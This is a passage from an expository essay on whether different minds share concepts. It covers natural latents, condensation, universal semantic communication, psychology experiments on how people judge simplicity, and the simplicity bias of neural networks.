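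One solution is to split the description of the drinks into a shared part and separate remainders. Let x₁ to xₙ be the records of n drinks, each a string of bits. Let Λ be a string for what the drinks have in common, and φ₁ to φₙ strings for the remaining details of each, so that the reference machine can reconstruct any xᵢ from Λ and φᵢ. The string Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

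- **Mediation:** Λ and all the remainders together are within ε bits of the shortest set of strings that can reconstruct every drink in this way.
- **Redundancy:** for each drink taken alone, Λ and some remainder are within ε′ bits of the shortest description of that drink.

Suppose the record of each drink takes 10,000 bits, of which 2,000 specify the recipe and 8,000 specify random details such as the positions of the bubbles. The shortest description of two drinks with the same recipe takes 18,000 bits, because the recipe only has to appear once. If Λ is exactly the recipe, it meets both conditions.

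Suppose Λ omits 500 bits of the recipe. Both remainders then have to include those bits, so the total rises to 18,500 bits and Λ fails mediation. If Λ instead includes the whole recipe and 300 bits about the bubbles in the first glass, the total for both drinks is still 18,000 bits, but using Λ to describe the second glass alone takes 10,300 bits, so Λ fails redundancy. To meet both conditions, Λ must contain everything the drinks share and nothing else.

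The central theorem concerns two strings that may come from different minds. If Λ satisfies mediation and Λ′ satisfies redundancy over the same data and on the same machine, then

K(Λ′|Λ) ≤ O(ε + ε′ + log K(x))

where x is the whole set of records and O( ) means "at most some fixed multiple of". A short program can therefore compute Λ′ from Λ. If both strings are natural latents, each satisfies both conditions, so the theorem applies in both directions and a short program can compute either string from the other.

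The proof relies on the fact that a string has few near-shortest programs. One can recover any particular one of them from the string by running all programs of the right length, keeping those that output the string, and picking the right one from that list. The instructions for doing this take only a few extra bits. By redundancy, Λ′ is part of a near-shortest program for each drink, so a short program can recover Λ′ from any one drink.

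Suppose Λ′ contained 100 bits that no short program could compute from Λ. Those bits could be recovered from each drink, so someone who already had Λ could still save about 100 bits by describing the two drinks together instead of separately. But by mediation, Λ already contains everything the drinks share, so no such saving is possible.

In a bar with only one kind of drink, this solves the customer's problem. The bartender makes a new drink by combining the recipe Λ′ with fresh random detail. The customer's Λ is nearly equivalent to Λ′, so the new drink also fits the customer's idea of the drink.

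With several kinds of drink, the two inductors also have to sort them in the same way. Suppose drinks 1, 2, 5 and 7 share one natural latent, drinks 3 and 4 share another, and drinks 6 and 8 share a third, while drinks from different groups share no information. Then only one sorting is possible, because two drinks belong together exactly when they share information, so if the customer points at drink 7, the bartender knows which recipe to use.

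Real drinks of different kinds do share features, such as being liquids in glasses, so in the argument all these lengths are conditional on the background knowledge that both inductors already have. The bar regulars' knowledge of liquids and glasses would also have to match, and the usual conjecture is that natural latents organize most of that knowledge too.

### The version with probabilities

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove a similar result that doesn't involve programs. Two agents, Alice and Bob, each have a probabilistic model of the same two observations, X₁ and X₂. The models make identical predictions but may explain the observations with different latent variables. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, without knowing which latent variable Bob uses.

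Their conditions correspond to the ones for drinks. A latent variable Λ satisfies mediation if X₁ and X₂ are independent once Λ is known, and it satisfies redundancy if either observation alone is enough to determine Λ. In the approximate version, entropy takes the place of program length. The entropy H(Λ|X₁) is the average number of bits still needed to specify Λ once X₁ is known, and redundancy requires this figure to be at most ε_red for each observation. Mediation requires that X₁ and X₂ give at most ε_med bits of information about each other once Λ is known. If Λ satisfies mediation and Λ′ satisfies redundancy, then

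H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

Wentworth and Lorell assume that Bob's latent variable satisfies mediation, because a model should explain how its observations are related. If Alice's latent is natural, then it is approximately a function of Bob's, whichever mediating latent Bob uses.

They also prove that Alice can get this guarantee only if her latent variable satisfies the redundancy condition. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, which trivially explains the relation between the observations because someone who already knows X₁ can learn nothing more about it from X₂. He could also choose X₂. If Alice's latent is a function of every latent Bob might choose, it must therefore be a function of X₁ and also a function of X₂, which is the redundancy condition.

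Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the theorem with a numerical example. Carol has a coin of unknown bias and considers every bias between 0 and 1 equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times and finds the median result, which is whichever of heads or tails came up more often. She then does the same with another 1,000 flips. X₁ and X₂ are the two batches of flips, Λ is the bias, and Λ′ is the median of the first batch.

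The bias satisfies mediation exactly, because the flips are independent once the bias is known. The median approximately satisfies redundancy, because the first batch determines it and the second batch nearly always has the same median unless the coin is close to fair. A batch of 1,000 flips gives the bias to within about 0.03, so the second batch leaves real doubt about the median only for biases within about 0.03 of one half. These biases make up 6 percent of the possibilities and leave roughly 1 bit of doubt, which suggests an average of 0.06 bits. Wentworth and Lorell's exact calculation gives 0.058.

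With ε_med = 0 and ε_red = 0.058, the theorem implies that someone who knows the bias needs at most about 0.12 more bits on average to specify the median. A more careful proof lowers this bound to 0.058 bits, because the first batch determines the median exactly and so contributes no error. Direct calculation gives about 0.04 bits, which is below both bounds.

This example also shows that translation can work in only one direction. The bias almost determines the median, but the median shows only whether the bias is above or below one half. If Alice thinks in medians and Bob thinks in biases, Bob can work out nearly everything Alice means, but Alice can't do the same for Bob. Similarly, if a human concept is a natural latent, a machine's model of the same observations must contain enough information to determine it. Our models are guaranteed to contain enough information to determine the machine's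 concepts only if those concepts are natural latents too.

Wentworth and Lorell also suggest why minds might settle on natural latents without trying to communicate. A natural latent is the smallest variable that satisfies mediation, so a system with limited internal capacity has a reason to use it when predicting one observation from another. It is also the largest variable that satisfies redundancy, so a system that must handle missing or faulty inputs has a reason to track it. They expect this but don't prove it.

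### Condensation

A single natural latent can't capture every kind of shared structure. For example, a lager and a stout have more in common with each other than either has with a wine. A latent containing only what all three drinks share fails mediation, because it leaves out what the two beers share. If the latent includes what the beers share, it fails redundancy, because that information can't be recovered from the wine.

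Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation allows for many overlapping latent variables. The review *Condensation* introduces it with the example of an information desk. Each visitor asks one or more questions from a fixed list, all at once. The answers are in a set of notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. The clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of the visitor's questions. The score is the total amount of text fetched, and it doesn't include the amount of text stored or the clerk's mental work.

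Suppose the desk handles questions about fluid mechanics, which needs 30 pages of its own, and population dynamics, which needs 20. Both also need the same 10 pages on differential equations. The subjects come from the review, but the page counts are invented. The table shows how many pages the clerk must fetch under three arrangements.

| Arrangement | Fluid mechanics only | Population dynamics only | Both |
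|---|---|---|---|
| One volume containing everything | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Two notebooks, each with its own copy of the differential equations | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| Three notebooks, with the differential equations in their own | 40 | 30 | 60 |

Keeping the differential equations in a separate notebook is at least as good as the alternatives for every visitor. Ordinary compression is judged only by total length, so by that standard three notebooks are no better than one dense volume. Condensation favors arrangements that make each question easy to answer, and here the best one gives the shared idea its own notebook.

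In the probabilistic version, latent variables replace notebooks and entropy replaces page counts. No arrangement can score below the information content of the answers, and Eisenstat calls a condensation perfect if it reaches this limit for every set of questions. A perfect condensation requires each latent variable to be recoverable from the answer to any single question it helps with, and the latent variables to be independent except for dependence that comes from more widely shared ones.

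Perfect condensation is often impossible, even approximately. Suppose a hallway light has two switches and is on whenever they are in the same position. Visitors may ask about either switch or about the light. If each switch is up or down at random, each answer takes 1 bit, and any two answers share no information. No notebook can usefully serve two questions, so the clerk needs three notebooks of 1 bit each. Yet any two answers determine the third, so a visitor who asks all three questions gets 3 bits when 2 would be enough.

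Eisenstat's comparison theorem concerns two perfect condensations of the same questions and answers. If you group any notebook in one condensation with every notebook that has all of its tags plus others, you can compute the group's contents from the corresponding notebooks in the other condensation, and vice versa. If the condensations are only approximately perfect, the correspondence is approximate too, and some information may be in neighboring notebooks.

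Natural latents are a special case of condensation. A natural latent over several observations gives a condensation with one notebook tagged for all of them and a separate notebook of leftover detail for each. The theorem that natural latents are equivalent then follows from Eisenstat's theorem. Condensation also allows notebooks tagged for several observations but not all, such as one for beers that doesn't apply to wine. In that respect it is much closer to a human vocabulary, which has words at many levels of generality.

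### Testing the assumptions

**A shared reference machine.** The customer and the bartender measure length on the same machine. If their machines differ, the permitted error grows by the length of an interpreter. With a recipe of 2,000 bits and an interpreter of 5,000, the theorem would guarantee nothing, since the bartender could always write out the whole recipe in 2,000 bits. But one interpreter can serve for many concepts, so its length matters less when two minds have thousands of concepts to compare.

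The probabilistic version avoids this problem but requires Alice and Bob to make the same predictions. Two Solomonoff inductors would come close to this after enough observations, but real networks might not. An approximate match might still be good enough in practice, though the mismatch would add to the error.

**An agreed division of the data.** Both inductors treat the bar as a collection of separate drinks before they look for categories. Wentworth and Lorell also assume that Alice and Bob agree on what counts as X₁ and X₂. Different divisions can produce different latents. If a machine cuts a film into early and late halves, the information they share will include the objects that stay in the scene throughout. If it cuts every frame into left and right sides, the two sides might share the color of the lighting, but not an object that stays on the left.

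Condensation replaces the agreed division with an agreed list of questions. This requirement is weaker in one way, because the questions needn't refer to anything directly observable. But two minds that care about different things will ask different questions. People divide the world into objects long before they can discuss how to do it, so assuming agreement leaves out a large part of what needs explaining.

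Most datasets have no natural latent. Two observations have an exact one only if some quantity can be determined from either observation alone and accounts for everything they have in common. For example, if two newspapers print the same weather report and otherwise unrelated stories, the weather report is their natural latent.

Physical examples of natural latents are approximate, and temperature is one of them. In a container of gas at a steady temperature, any moderately large region is enough to estimate the temperature precisely. Given the temperature, the detailed motions of molecules in one region reveal almost nothing about those in a distant region.

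The approximation can be worse than it looks. Wentworth and Lorell expect the bias of a die to be an approximate natural latent between the two halves of a long series of rolls. But no finite series determines the bias to many decimal places, so the exact bias fails redundancy. Rounding the bias to one decimal place helps, because the two halves will then usually agree on it, but the rounded figure satisfies mediation less well, because the halves still share information about the second decimal place.

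We don't know how much of the world has this structure. When data comes from feeding random noise into one fixed generator, the generator is probably a natural latent in the Kolmogorov sense. Many natural kinds of thing resemble such data, as trees of one species do because they grow from similar genes. This gives some reason to expect that two good compressors could translate each other's concept of a tree, but it is weak evidence about concepts such as justice.

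**All three theories ignore how long a translation takes.** The program in the proof about drinks is short because it can search for as long as it needs. For a drink whose shortest description is 10,000 bits, it may have to run 2^10,000 programs. In the probabilistic version, "Alice's latent is a function of Bob's" means that Bob's value determines Alice's, but computing Alice's value from Bob's could take longer than the age of the universe. The clerk at Eisenstat's information desk has unlimited time to interpret the notebooks.

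This changes how the theorems apply to an AI whose shortest program simulates physics and has no part that represents trees. Suppose that "tree" is a natural latent over the records of several trees, and that the physics program is a near-shortest joint description of the same records. Then a short program can compute the concept from the physics program, but it would take too long to run for anyone to use it.

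The review of condensation also finds the rules for fetching notebooks artificial. If the clerk had more freedom in choosing what to fetch, the best strategy would be to store a compressed answer to every possible request, and the shared notebooks would disappear. Penalizing storage as well as retrieval would bring them back. The review suggests that a better theory would balance storage space against retrieval effort. Human memory is subject to both constraints, and thinking also takes us time.

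### Two cameras

The theorems compare minds that have the same observations. The LessWrong post *Abstractions are not Natural* argues that when minds share abstractions, it is almost entirely because the minds are similar. Two systems might have the same goals and explore the same world, one through a color camera and the other through a black-and-white camera. The first might acquire a concept of blue that the second lacks. Defenders of the natural abstraction hypothesis would attribute this to the cameras, but the post contends that they can explain away every other difference between minds in a similar way, until the hypothesis applies only to minds that are alike in every respect.

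The post also describes a game on a grid of 36 black or white pixels, in which a player can move around and change the color of one pixel at a time. One player scores points for making the top half black and the bottom half white, and another for making a white border around a black square. If both have to use short programs, the first will probably develop the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", and the second "border" and "middle". They observe the same grid under the same constraints, but their concepts differ because their goals differ. A player with unlimited memory might need none of these concepts, since it could store a separate instruction for every pixel.

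One commenter accepts that weak or specialized systems may differ in these ways but predicts that highly capable, general-purpose ones will converge. People can't see infrared light or radio waves, for example, but we developed concepts for both as our abilities grew. On this view, each environment has a discrete set of natural abstractions. A limited mind uses some of them, and a more capable mind uses nearly all or can learn them when needed. The commenter agrees that widespread failure to converge among capable systems with different goals would refute the hypothesis.

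Another reply is to put both pixel players on the same board. Each would then have to anticipate the other's moves, so the first player would have a reason to learn the concept of a border after all. People and an AI that share a world are in a similar position, because each affects what the other is trying to do.

These replies answer the objection about cameras better than the one about unlimited memory. The commenter who predicts convergence says a system could work without natural abstractions but would need exponentially more computation or data. This is a good reason to expect convergence in real machines, but not in a Solomonoff inductor. Even if the replies are right, a capable machine could have many concepts that we lack. If it uses nearly all the abstractions in its environment and we use only some, it may understand us much better than we understand it.

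### Communication without shared concepts

Two parties may not need matching concepts if they only want to get something done. In *Towards Universal Semantic Communication* (2007), Juba and Sudan asked whether two intelligent beings could communicate meaningfully without any common language or background. In their setting, a user wants a server's help with a computation. In *Universal Semantic Communication II* (2009), they extended the question to goals in general and argued that communication is feasible if the parties' goals are compatible and can be verified.

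Suppose the user wants to know the factors of a very large number. Finding them is hard, but the user can check a proposed answer by multiplying. The user can therefore try every possible program for talking to the server, starting with the shortest. Each program sends messages in some format and interprets the replies in some way. If the result fails the multiplication test, the user moves on to the next program. If any program would work with this server, the user eventually reaches it, as long as the failed attempts haven't permanently stopped the server from helping.

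The user needs a way to detect success, or at least progress, but never has to know what the server's messages mean to the server. Goldreich, Juba and Sudan prove in *A theory of goal oriented communication* that sensing progress is enough to overcome an initial misunderstanding, and in certain settings is also necessary.

This makes communication possible where the user can check an answer, but it doesn't amount to explanation. A person could use the same method to get correct factors from a machine whose concepts were completely alien, but not to learn why the machine had chosen one plan over another, unless there were some way to test whether an account of the machine's reasons was true.

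Communication is harder to establish when both parties try to adapt to each other at once. *Universal Communication via Robust Coordination* (Leshno and Sudan, 2013) illustrates this with two business travelers who often visit the same cities and want to have dinner together. Every city has two equally good restaurants, and the travelers choose at the same time without consulting each other. One traveler can learn the other's rule if it is fixed, but if both keep adjusting in the same way, they may miss each other forever. The paper proves that no deterministic strategy can guarantee eventual success if the travelers start in exactly symmetrical positions. Random choices solve the problem, because eventually one traveler will happen to be learning while the other stays predictable.

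The search is extremely slow. In *Efficient Semantic Communication via Compatible Beliefs*, Juba and Sudan (2010) acknowledge that inefficiency is a principal criticism of their earlier results. There are about a million 20-bit programs, and at one second each the user could try them all in 12 days. Trying all 100-bit programs would take about 4 × 10^22 years. Each additional bit doubles the number of programs, so the search time grows exponentially with the length of the program the user needs.

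Even a cleverer user can't always avoid this long search. A server might ignore everything until it receives a particular 100-bit password. It would help a user who knew the password, but any other user would have to guess, and each wrong guess would rule out only one password. To shorten the search, the user has to start with some idea of which programs are likely to work. If it gives the right program a probability of one in a thousand and tries the most likely programs first, it will need at most a thousand attempts.

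The same arithmetic applies to searching for a translation between two natural latents. A 200-bit translating program is negligible next to a million-bit concept, so by the standards of Kolmogorov complexity the two minds would have nearly the same concept. But someone who had to find that program by trial and error would face 2^200 possibilities.

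## What do people find simple?

A search for a way to communicate goes faster if the searcher can already guess which programs are likely to work. People have similar expectations about categories and patterns, and psychologists have tested whether these amount to a preference for short descriptions. If they do, people should learn a category more easily when its rule is short, and remember a sequence better when a short rule generates it.

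These experiments can't compare people with Kolmogorov complexity itself, because the materials are too small. A category defined on four yes-or-no features divides only 16 possible objects, so 16 bits are enough to specify it. The complexities of two such categories therefore differ by at most slightly more than 16 bits, and a change of reference machine could easily reverse their order. Psychologists instead choose a small language in which they can find the shortest description of a category, and test whether the length of that description predicts what people find difficult.

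### Learning categories

In *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning*, Feldman (2000) showed people drawings of amoebas whose nuclei varied in shape, size, shading and number. Each feature had two possible values. Participants saw every possible amoeba on a screen, with the members of an invented species in the top half and all the others in the bottom half. After 10 to 20 seconds the amoebas disappeared, and participants then saw them one at a time and had to say whether each belonged to the species. The experiments covered 41 types of category, and 215 people took part.

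Feldman measured each category's Boolean complexity, the number of times features appear in the shortest formula that defines the category using "and", "or" and "not". Suppose a species contains amoebas with large dark nuclei and amoebas with large light nuclei. The formula "large and dark, or large and light" mentions features four times, but it shortens to "large", so the complexity is 1. If the species instead contains amoebas with large dark nuclei and amoebas with small light nuclei, the formula "large and dark, or small and light" can't be shortened, so the complexity is 4.

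Accuracy fell as complexity rose. Feldman's measure also accounted for a 1961 result by Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins on six types of category. The shortest formulas for these types have lengths of 1, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 10. People find the types with longer formulas harder, and the three of length 6 about equally hard.

Participants also did better when the smaller group of amoebas was labelled "examples", although the formula has the same length either way. Feldman uses this to explain why people learn "large and dark" more easily than "large or dark". Both rules separate one combination of features from the other three, but the examples are the single combination under "and" and the other three under "or". Formula length and labelling together explained about half of the variation in accuracy. Feldman attributes the rest to unknown strategies and processing limits.

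In this task, then, how hard people find a concept follows its description length fairly well, in a language of "and", "or" and "not" with features supplied by the experimenter. *The logic of human learning* (Chater, 2000) called the result important but noted its restricted domain. Later experiments extended that domain somewhat. *Categorization Under Complexity* (Fass and Feldman, 2002) found that minimum description length gave a good account of how people learn two-dimensional categories, including very irregular ones. *Probing the Compositionality of Intuitive Functions* (Schulz, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2016) found that when people predict how a curve will continue, they prefer continuations composed of simple building blocks.

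### Inferring the primitives

Feldman chose his language in advance. Many cognitive scientists hold that people think in a "language of thought", building complex concepts by combining basic ones, called primitives. If so, the primitives determine which concepts have short descriptions.

Logicians call the rule "circle or blue, but not both" an "exclusive or". The table shows how many logical operations it takes to write this rule and two others in each of three languages. One language has only the operation NAND, which means "not both" and can be used to build every other logical operation.

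| Rule | And, or, not | And, or, not, exclusive or | NAND only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle or blue (or both) | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Circle or blue, but not both | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Not both circle and blue | 2 | 2 | 1 |

All three languages can express the same rules, but which rule is simplest depends on the language. This is the same problem as "grue", except that here an experiment can help. If people find the exclusive "or" rule much harder than the ordinary "or" rule, they probably don't have exclusive "or" as a simple primitive.

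Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2016), in *The Logical Primitives of Thought*, tested this idea by asking 1,596 people online to work out the meaning of "wudsy", a word in an alien language. Participants saw a set of up to five shapes, judged which ones were wudsy, and then saw the right answers, which stayed on the screen while they moved on to the next set. Each person did this for 25 sets per concept. The 108 concepts ranged from "blue" to rules such as "the same shape as a blue object".

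Piantadosi and colleagues then built a model learner that favors short rules and ran it with different sets of primitives. Each set predicts different mistakes during learning, because the learner first tries the rules that are short when written with those primitives. The researchers fitted the models to people's answers on one list of examples and tested them on another.

Participants found "circle or blue" easier than "circle or blue, but not both". The first was among the easiest third of the concepts and the second in the middle third, although guessing would give about the same score on both. For the purely logical concepts, languages with only NAND, or only its counterpart NOR ("neither"), predicted people's answers significantly worse than the best language, which had "and", "or", "not", "implies" and "if and only if". But the data couldn't distinguish the best language from several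 others, including one with only "and", "or" and "not". "If and only if" is the opposite of exclusive or, so the experiment leaves open whether people have a built-in operation for either.

A preference for short rules mattered more than the exact choice of primitives. When Piantadosi and colleagues removed that preference but kept the best language, their model explained only 6 percent of the variation in average difficulty between concepts, down from 60 percent. With the NAND-only language, the model still explained 84 percent of the variation in people's responses, against 88 percent with the best language. People's judgements are therefore close to description length in a rich logical language and, in this small domain, not very far from it in a strange one.

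The experiment also counts against the idea that people judge simplicity by how briefly they can describe something in English. "Exactly one object is blue" is a short sentence, but it was one of the hardest concepts to learn. Participants who had to describe their rule in words often wrote something ambiguous. For example, people learning "the unique tallest" and "one of the tallest" both wrote "tallest". Piantadosi and colleagues take this as some evidence that participants didn't represent the concepts in English.

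They also caution that many everyday concepts, particularly natural kinds such as animals, may not be logical rules at all. The features were again given in advance. Someone explaining a shipwreck must first decide which features are relevant, and these experiments don't test that step.

### Remembering sequences

Memory tests are another way to study what people find simple, because a sequence takes up less space in memory when it is compressed. *A theory of memory for binary sequences* (Planton, van Kerkoerle and colleagues, 2021) reports five experiments, each with 18 to 32 adults. Participants heard a sequence of high and low tones repeatedly and were asked to press a key when one tone was wrong.

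The proposed mental language has two instructions, "same" and "change", plus the ability to repeat any instruction or group of instructions a given number of times. Repetitions can contain other repetitions. Each instruction adds a fixed amount to a sequence's description length, and a number adds more the more digits it has. In this language, 16 alternating tones (ABABAB and so on) have the same description length as eight As followed by eight Bs, because both descriptions need two instructions and two digits.

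Across ten 16-tone sequences, the length of the shortest description predicted performance almost perfectly. Its correlation was 0.98 with a combined score for speed and errors, and 0.94 with people's own ratings of complexity. The alternating sequence and the one with two long runs were about equally easy, as the theory predicts. For the most complex sequence, people detected only 41 percent of the wrong tones. With 12 tones, the correlations fell to about 0.6. With six tones, description length made no difference once the researchers excluded the trivial sequence AAAAAA, probably because people can remember six tones as they are.

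People apparently group identical neighbors first and then compress the groups, so they miss some of the shortest descriptions in their own mental language. For example, the shortest description of the tone sequence ABBAAB treats it as three pairs, AB, BA and AB. This splits the two adjacent Bs and the two adjacent As, which people seem to hear as units. When Planton and colleagues allowed only descriptions that keep runs of identical tones together, the complexity of ABBAAB rose from 5 to 9, and the theory as a whole fitted the data better.

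Both versions of the theory beat six rival measures, including standard data compression and an estimate of Kolmogorov complexity. Planton and colleagues designed their language first and picked the longer sequences themselves, which could have favored the language. However, the result also held for the shorter sequences, where they tested every six-tone pattern and every eight-tone pattern with equal numbers of As and Bs. People also reacted faster to a wrong tone when it broke a common transition, such as B followed by A, so compression isn't the only process involved.

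### Judging randomness

Most people think a fair coin is less likely to produce HTHTHTHT than HTHHTHTT. In fact each has a probability of 1 in 256. Gauvrit, Singmann and colleagues (2014), in *Algorithmic complexity for psychology*, draw on research by the psychologist Thomas Griffiths and others to suggest that people are sensibly answering a different question, namely whether chance or some rule produced the sequence. By Bayes' theorem, a sequence s changes the odds in favor of chance by the factor

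P(s | chance) / P(s | rule)

The top of the fraction is 1/256 for both sequences. The bottom is larger for HTHTHTHT, because more simple rules produce it. If the bottom were four times as large for HTHTHTHT as for HTHHTHTT, then HTHHTHTT would be four times as strong as evidence for chance.

Gauvrit and colleagues treat P(s | rule) as the probability that a randomly chosen program outputs the string s. They estimate it with the coding theorem method, in which they run small Turing machines on blank tapes, stop any that run too long, and count how often each string comes out. A string's estimated complexity is minus the base-2 logarithm of its share of the outputs, so one that makes up a millionth of the outputs gets about 20 bits.

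*Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (2012) gives output counts for all of the roughly 25 trillion machines with five states and two symbols. Symmetries reduced the number that had to run to fewer than 10 trillion, which still took 450 days of computing. The results cover every binary string of up to 11 digits and most of those with 12 to 16. Ordinary compression software doesn't work for strings this short because it makes them longer.

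The method relies on Leonid Levin's coding theorem, which states that minus the logarithm of a string's probability equals its Kolmogorov complexity to within a constant. In *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?*, Vitányi (2020) objects that this constant is much more than 100 bits, far too large to ignore when the complexities in question are below about 20 bits. The theorem also allows the error to differ from string to string, so even the ranking of strings by complexity could be wrong. He also argues that one published version of the formula gives probabilities that add up to infinity instead of at most 1. He concludes that the method is suggestive but cannot be proved correct as it stands.

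Gauvrit and colleagues had already conceded in 2014 that no theorem guarantees that their method ranks short strings correctly. They defended it with empirical evidence. The ranking stayed the same when they used more or fewer machines, and very different kinds of simple computer gave correlated results. For longer strings, where compression software does work, their method largely agreed with it.

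This stability suggests that the method measures something real, but not that it measures Kolmogorov complexity. Strings of ten digits have no machine-independent ranking, because the invariance theorem allows any order. It is safer to treat the estimate as an average description length over one family of very small machines, and to ask how well it matches human judgement.

The estimates reflect some of the biases people show when they judge or imitate randomness, but they match people's memory less well. In the tone experiments, the estimates rose steeply with length, from about 14–16 bits for six tones to 31–35 bits for twelve. Yet people did slightly better with the twelve tones AAAAAABBBBBB than with the six tones ABAAAB. Planton and colleagues also mention models that fit people's judgments of randomness well. These models use machines much weaker than a general-purpose computer, and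 the machines can recognize repetitions, alternations and symmetries but little else.

### Why people's judgements differ from K

A person's judgement of simplicity can differ from Kolmogorov complexity because the person's mental language has different primitives from the reference machine. In the logical examples, a short definition is enough to make up for the difference. Someone whose mental language lacks "exclusive or" can define it once, using four operations, and then use it as a single operation, just as an English speaker can define "blick". Nobody has measured how long the definitions would have to be for a whole human vocabulary.

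Limits of memory and time can keep people from finding a short description even when their own language contains it. ABBAAB is a mild case, and the digits of pi, which look random to everyone, are an extreme one. Unlike a difference in primitives, this kind of mismatch should shrink when people have paper, more time or a hint. It may also matter less outside mathematics. Vitányi assumes that natural data contain few disguised regularities like pi, and mostly ones that a good compressor can find. If so, people lose little by missing the disguised ones.

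People can also be indifferent to simplicity when a sequence is short enough to remember easily. Description length mattered a great deal for sequences of 16 tones but not at all for sequences of six. An ideal learner using the Solomonoff prior always gives the shorter program more weight, whereas people seem to look for a compressed description mainly when the uncompressed one won't fit in memory.

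Prior knowledge also shortens descriptions. *Chunking and Redintegration in Verbal Short-Term Memory* describes an experiment by Brady and colleagues in which people saw four circles for one second, each with two rings of different colors, and then had to recall one ring. Some colors appeared together more often than others. People recalled these pairs better, and they seemed able to hold more items in memory as the experiment went on. They had learned which colors go together, so they could fit more items into the same amount of memory. In a related study by Mathy and Feldman, people remembered lists of digits better when the lists contained runs such as 3456, which have a short description only for someone who knows how to count.

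Unlike K(x), conditional complexity, K(x|y), takes such knowledge into account. Most of the English speaker's preference for the storm over the sea-dragon comes from such knowledge. An AI with the same experience might share the preference, whatever language its programs were written in.

### How much do people differ from one another?

The best results above are averages across participants. When Planton and colleagues calculated the correlation between description length and performance separately for each participant, it averaged only 0.31 and varied widely. Noise explains some of this, since one person's scores are less reliable than a group's. But people may also compress in different ways. In the "wudsy" experiment, individuals tended to get the rule suddenly, each at a different point, and then answer almost perfectly. Some never got the harder rules. Averaging their answers produces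 a smooth curve, which can hide the different hypotheses people were trying.

The little evidence from different cultures suggests that people share some primitives. The language of "same", "change" and "repeat" is a reduced version of one that members of the same group designed for sequences of positions around an octagon. Planton and colleagues report that the earlier language predicted which sequences seemed regular to educated adults, Amazonian adults without schooling and young children. However, regular shapes and repetitions are among the concepts all people are most likely to share, so this result may not extend to more specialized ones.

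Gauvrit, Zenil and colleagues (2017) ran the largest study of the effect of age, *Human behavioral complexity peaks at age 25*. They asked 3,429 people aged 4 to 91 to do five short online tasks, such as inventing a series of 12 coin tosses that would look random to someone else. They scored the answers with the disputed method based on small Turing machines. Estimated complexity rose through childhood, peaked at around 25, declined slowly until about 60 and then fell faster. Neither level of education nor a background in science rather than the humanities had a significant effect.

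Producing a random-looking series takes attention and the ability to suppress habits, as well as a judgement of what looks random. The task closest to pure judgement was probably the one in which people colored squares in a grid and could change them until they were satisfied. Scores on it were almost unrelated to scores on the other four tasks, so the age curve may reflect self-control more than people's sense of simplicity. We also can't learn much about culture from the sample, since about 95 percent of the participants were native speakers of French, German, English or Spanish.

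A background in science is also a crude measure of expertise. The memory experiments suggest that expertise should matter most when it provides specific knowledge. A phone number that ends in 1789 is easier to remember for someone who knows when the French Revolution began, and two specialists who have learned different regularities will have short descriptions for different things. So even if everyone shares the same few primitives, what people find simple could diverge a great deal as they learn.

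## Do neural networks prefer the same simple hypotheses as people?

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of simple calculations that use adjustable numbers called parameters. Training starts with random parameters and changes them in small steps until the outputs match a set of examples. Networks aren't explicitly trained to find simple rules, and large ones have more than enough parameters to memorize their examples. Yet they usually predict new cases well, which they couldn't do if training picked at random from the many functions that fit the examples. Researchers still disagree about why, but one explanation is that networks have a built-in bias toward simple functions.

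### Why random parameters give simple functions

Many different parameter settings make a network compute the same function. Suppose a single artificial neuron has seven inputs, each 0 or 1. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and outputs 1 if the total is positive. If the constant is large enough to outweigh all the negative weights together, the neuron outputs 1 for every combination of inputs, so a huge range of settings gives this very simple function. A function that outputs 1 for an irregular scattering of combinations needs many neurons with carefully balanced weights, and far fewer settings produce it.

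If we choose all the parameters at random, each function f therefore has some probability P(f) of coming up. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, give an approximate upper limit on it:

P(f) ≲ 2^(−a × K̃(f) + b)

Here K̃(f) is a computable estimate of the function's Kolmogorov complexity, and a and b are constants that don't depend on f. If a is 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the limit. The formula resembles the Solomonoff prior, with random parameters in place of the coin tosses that generate a random program.

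*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) explains that the theory behind this limit predicts what form a simplicity bias will take if networks have one, but doesn't prove that they do. The limit requires complex functions to be rare, but simple ones can be rare too. For example, the rule "output 1 if an odd number of inputs are 1" fits in a line of code, but the limit allows a network to almost never compute it.

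### What happens when the bias is weaker

Mingard and colleagues tested the idea on functions of seven yes-or-no inputs. Seven inputs have 128 possible combinations, so 128 binary digits describe each function completely, and there are 2^128 functions (about 3 × 10^38). The researchers sampled 100 million random parameter settings for each type of network and recorded which functions the networks produced. The probability of a function fell steeply as its complexity rose.

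The researchers varied the strength of this bias to find out whether it explains successful learning. In one type of network, drawing the starting parameters from a wider range weakens the preference for simple functions. They trained a strongly biased and a weakly biased version of this network on 64 of the 128 combinations and tested both on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit the training half perfectly, and a learner that picked one at random would, on average, get half the test answers wrong.

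When the correct function was simple, the strongly biased network made far fewer errors than the weakly biased one. It most often learned a function simpler than the correct one, while the weakly biased network usually learned a more complex one. When the correct function was very complex, both networks did poorly. A simplicity bias therefore helps only to the extent that the world has simple patterns.

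Mingard and colleagues estimate that even the weakly biased network gave the simplest functions about 10^25 times the average probability. This was still too weak a bias to keep complex functions from dominating as a group, because there are so many more of them. There are roughly 2^K functions of complexity K, so a learner has to make each one about 2^K times less likely just to offset their number. The strongly biased network came close to this balance.

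Training seems to add little to the bias. In these experiments, training produced each function that fit the examples about as often as random sampling did when samples that didn't fit were discarded. The preference for simplicity therefore comes mainly from the network's design and its random starting point.

The estimate K̃ is a weak point. Mingard and colleagues used Lempel-Ziv complexity, a measure related to file compression that counts the new patterns in a string, read from start to end. It detects repetition but not every short program, so it would give 128 binary digits of pi a high score. Other estimates gave similar results, but 128-digit strings are so short that changing the reference machine can reorder many of them by Kolmogorov complexity. The experiments therefore support a bias toward regular, repetitive functions, not toward low Kolmogorov complexity specifically. They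 also don't show that people would find the same functions simple.

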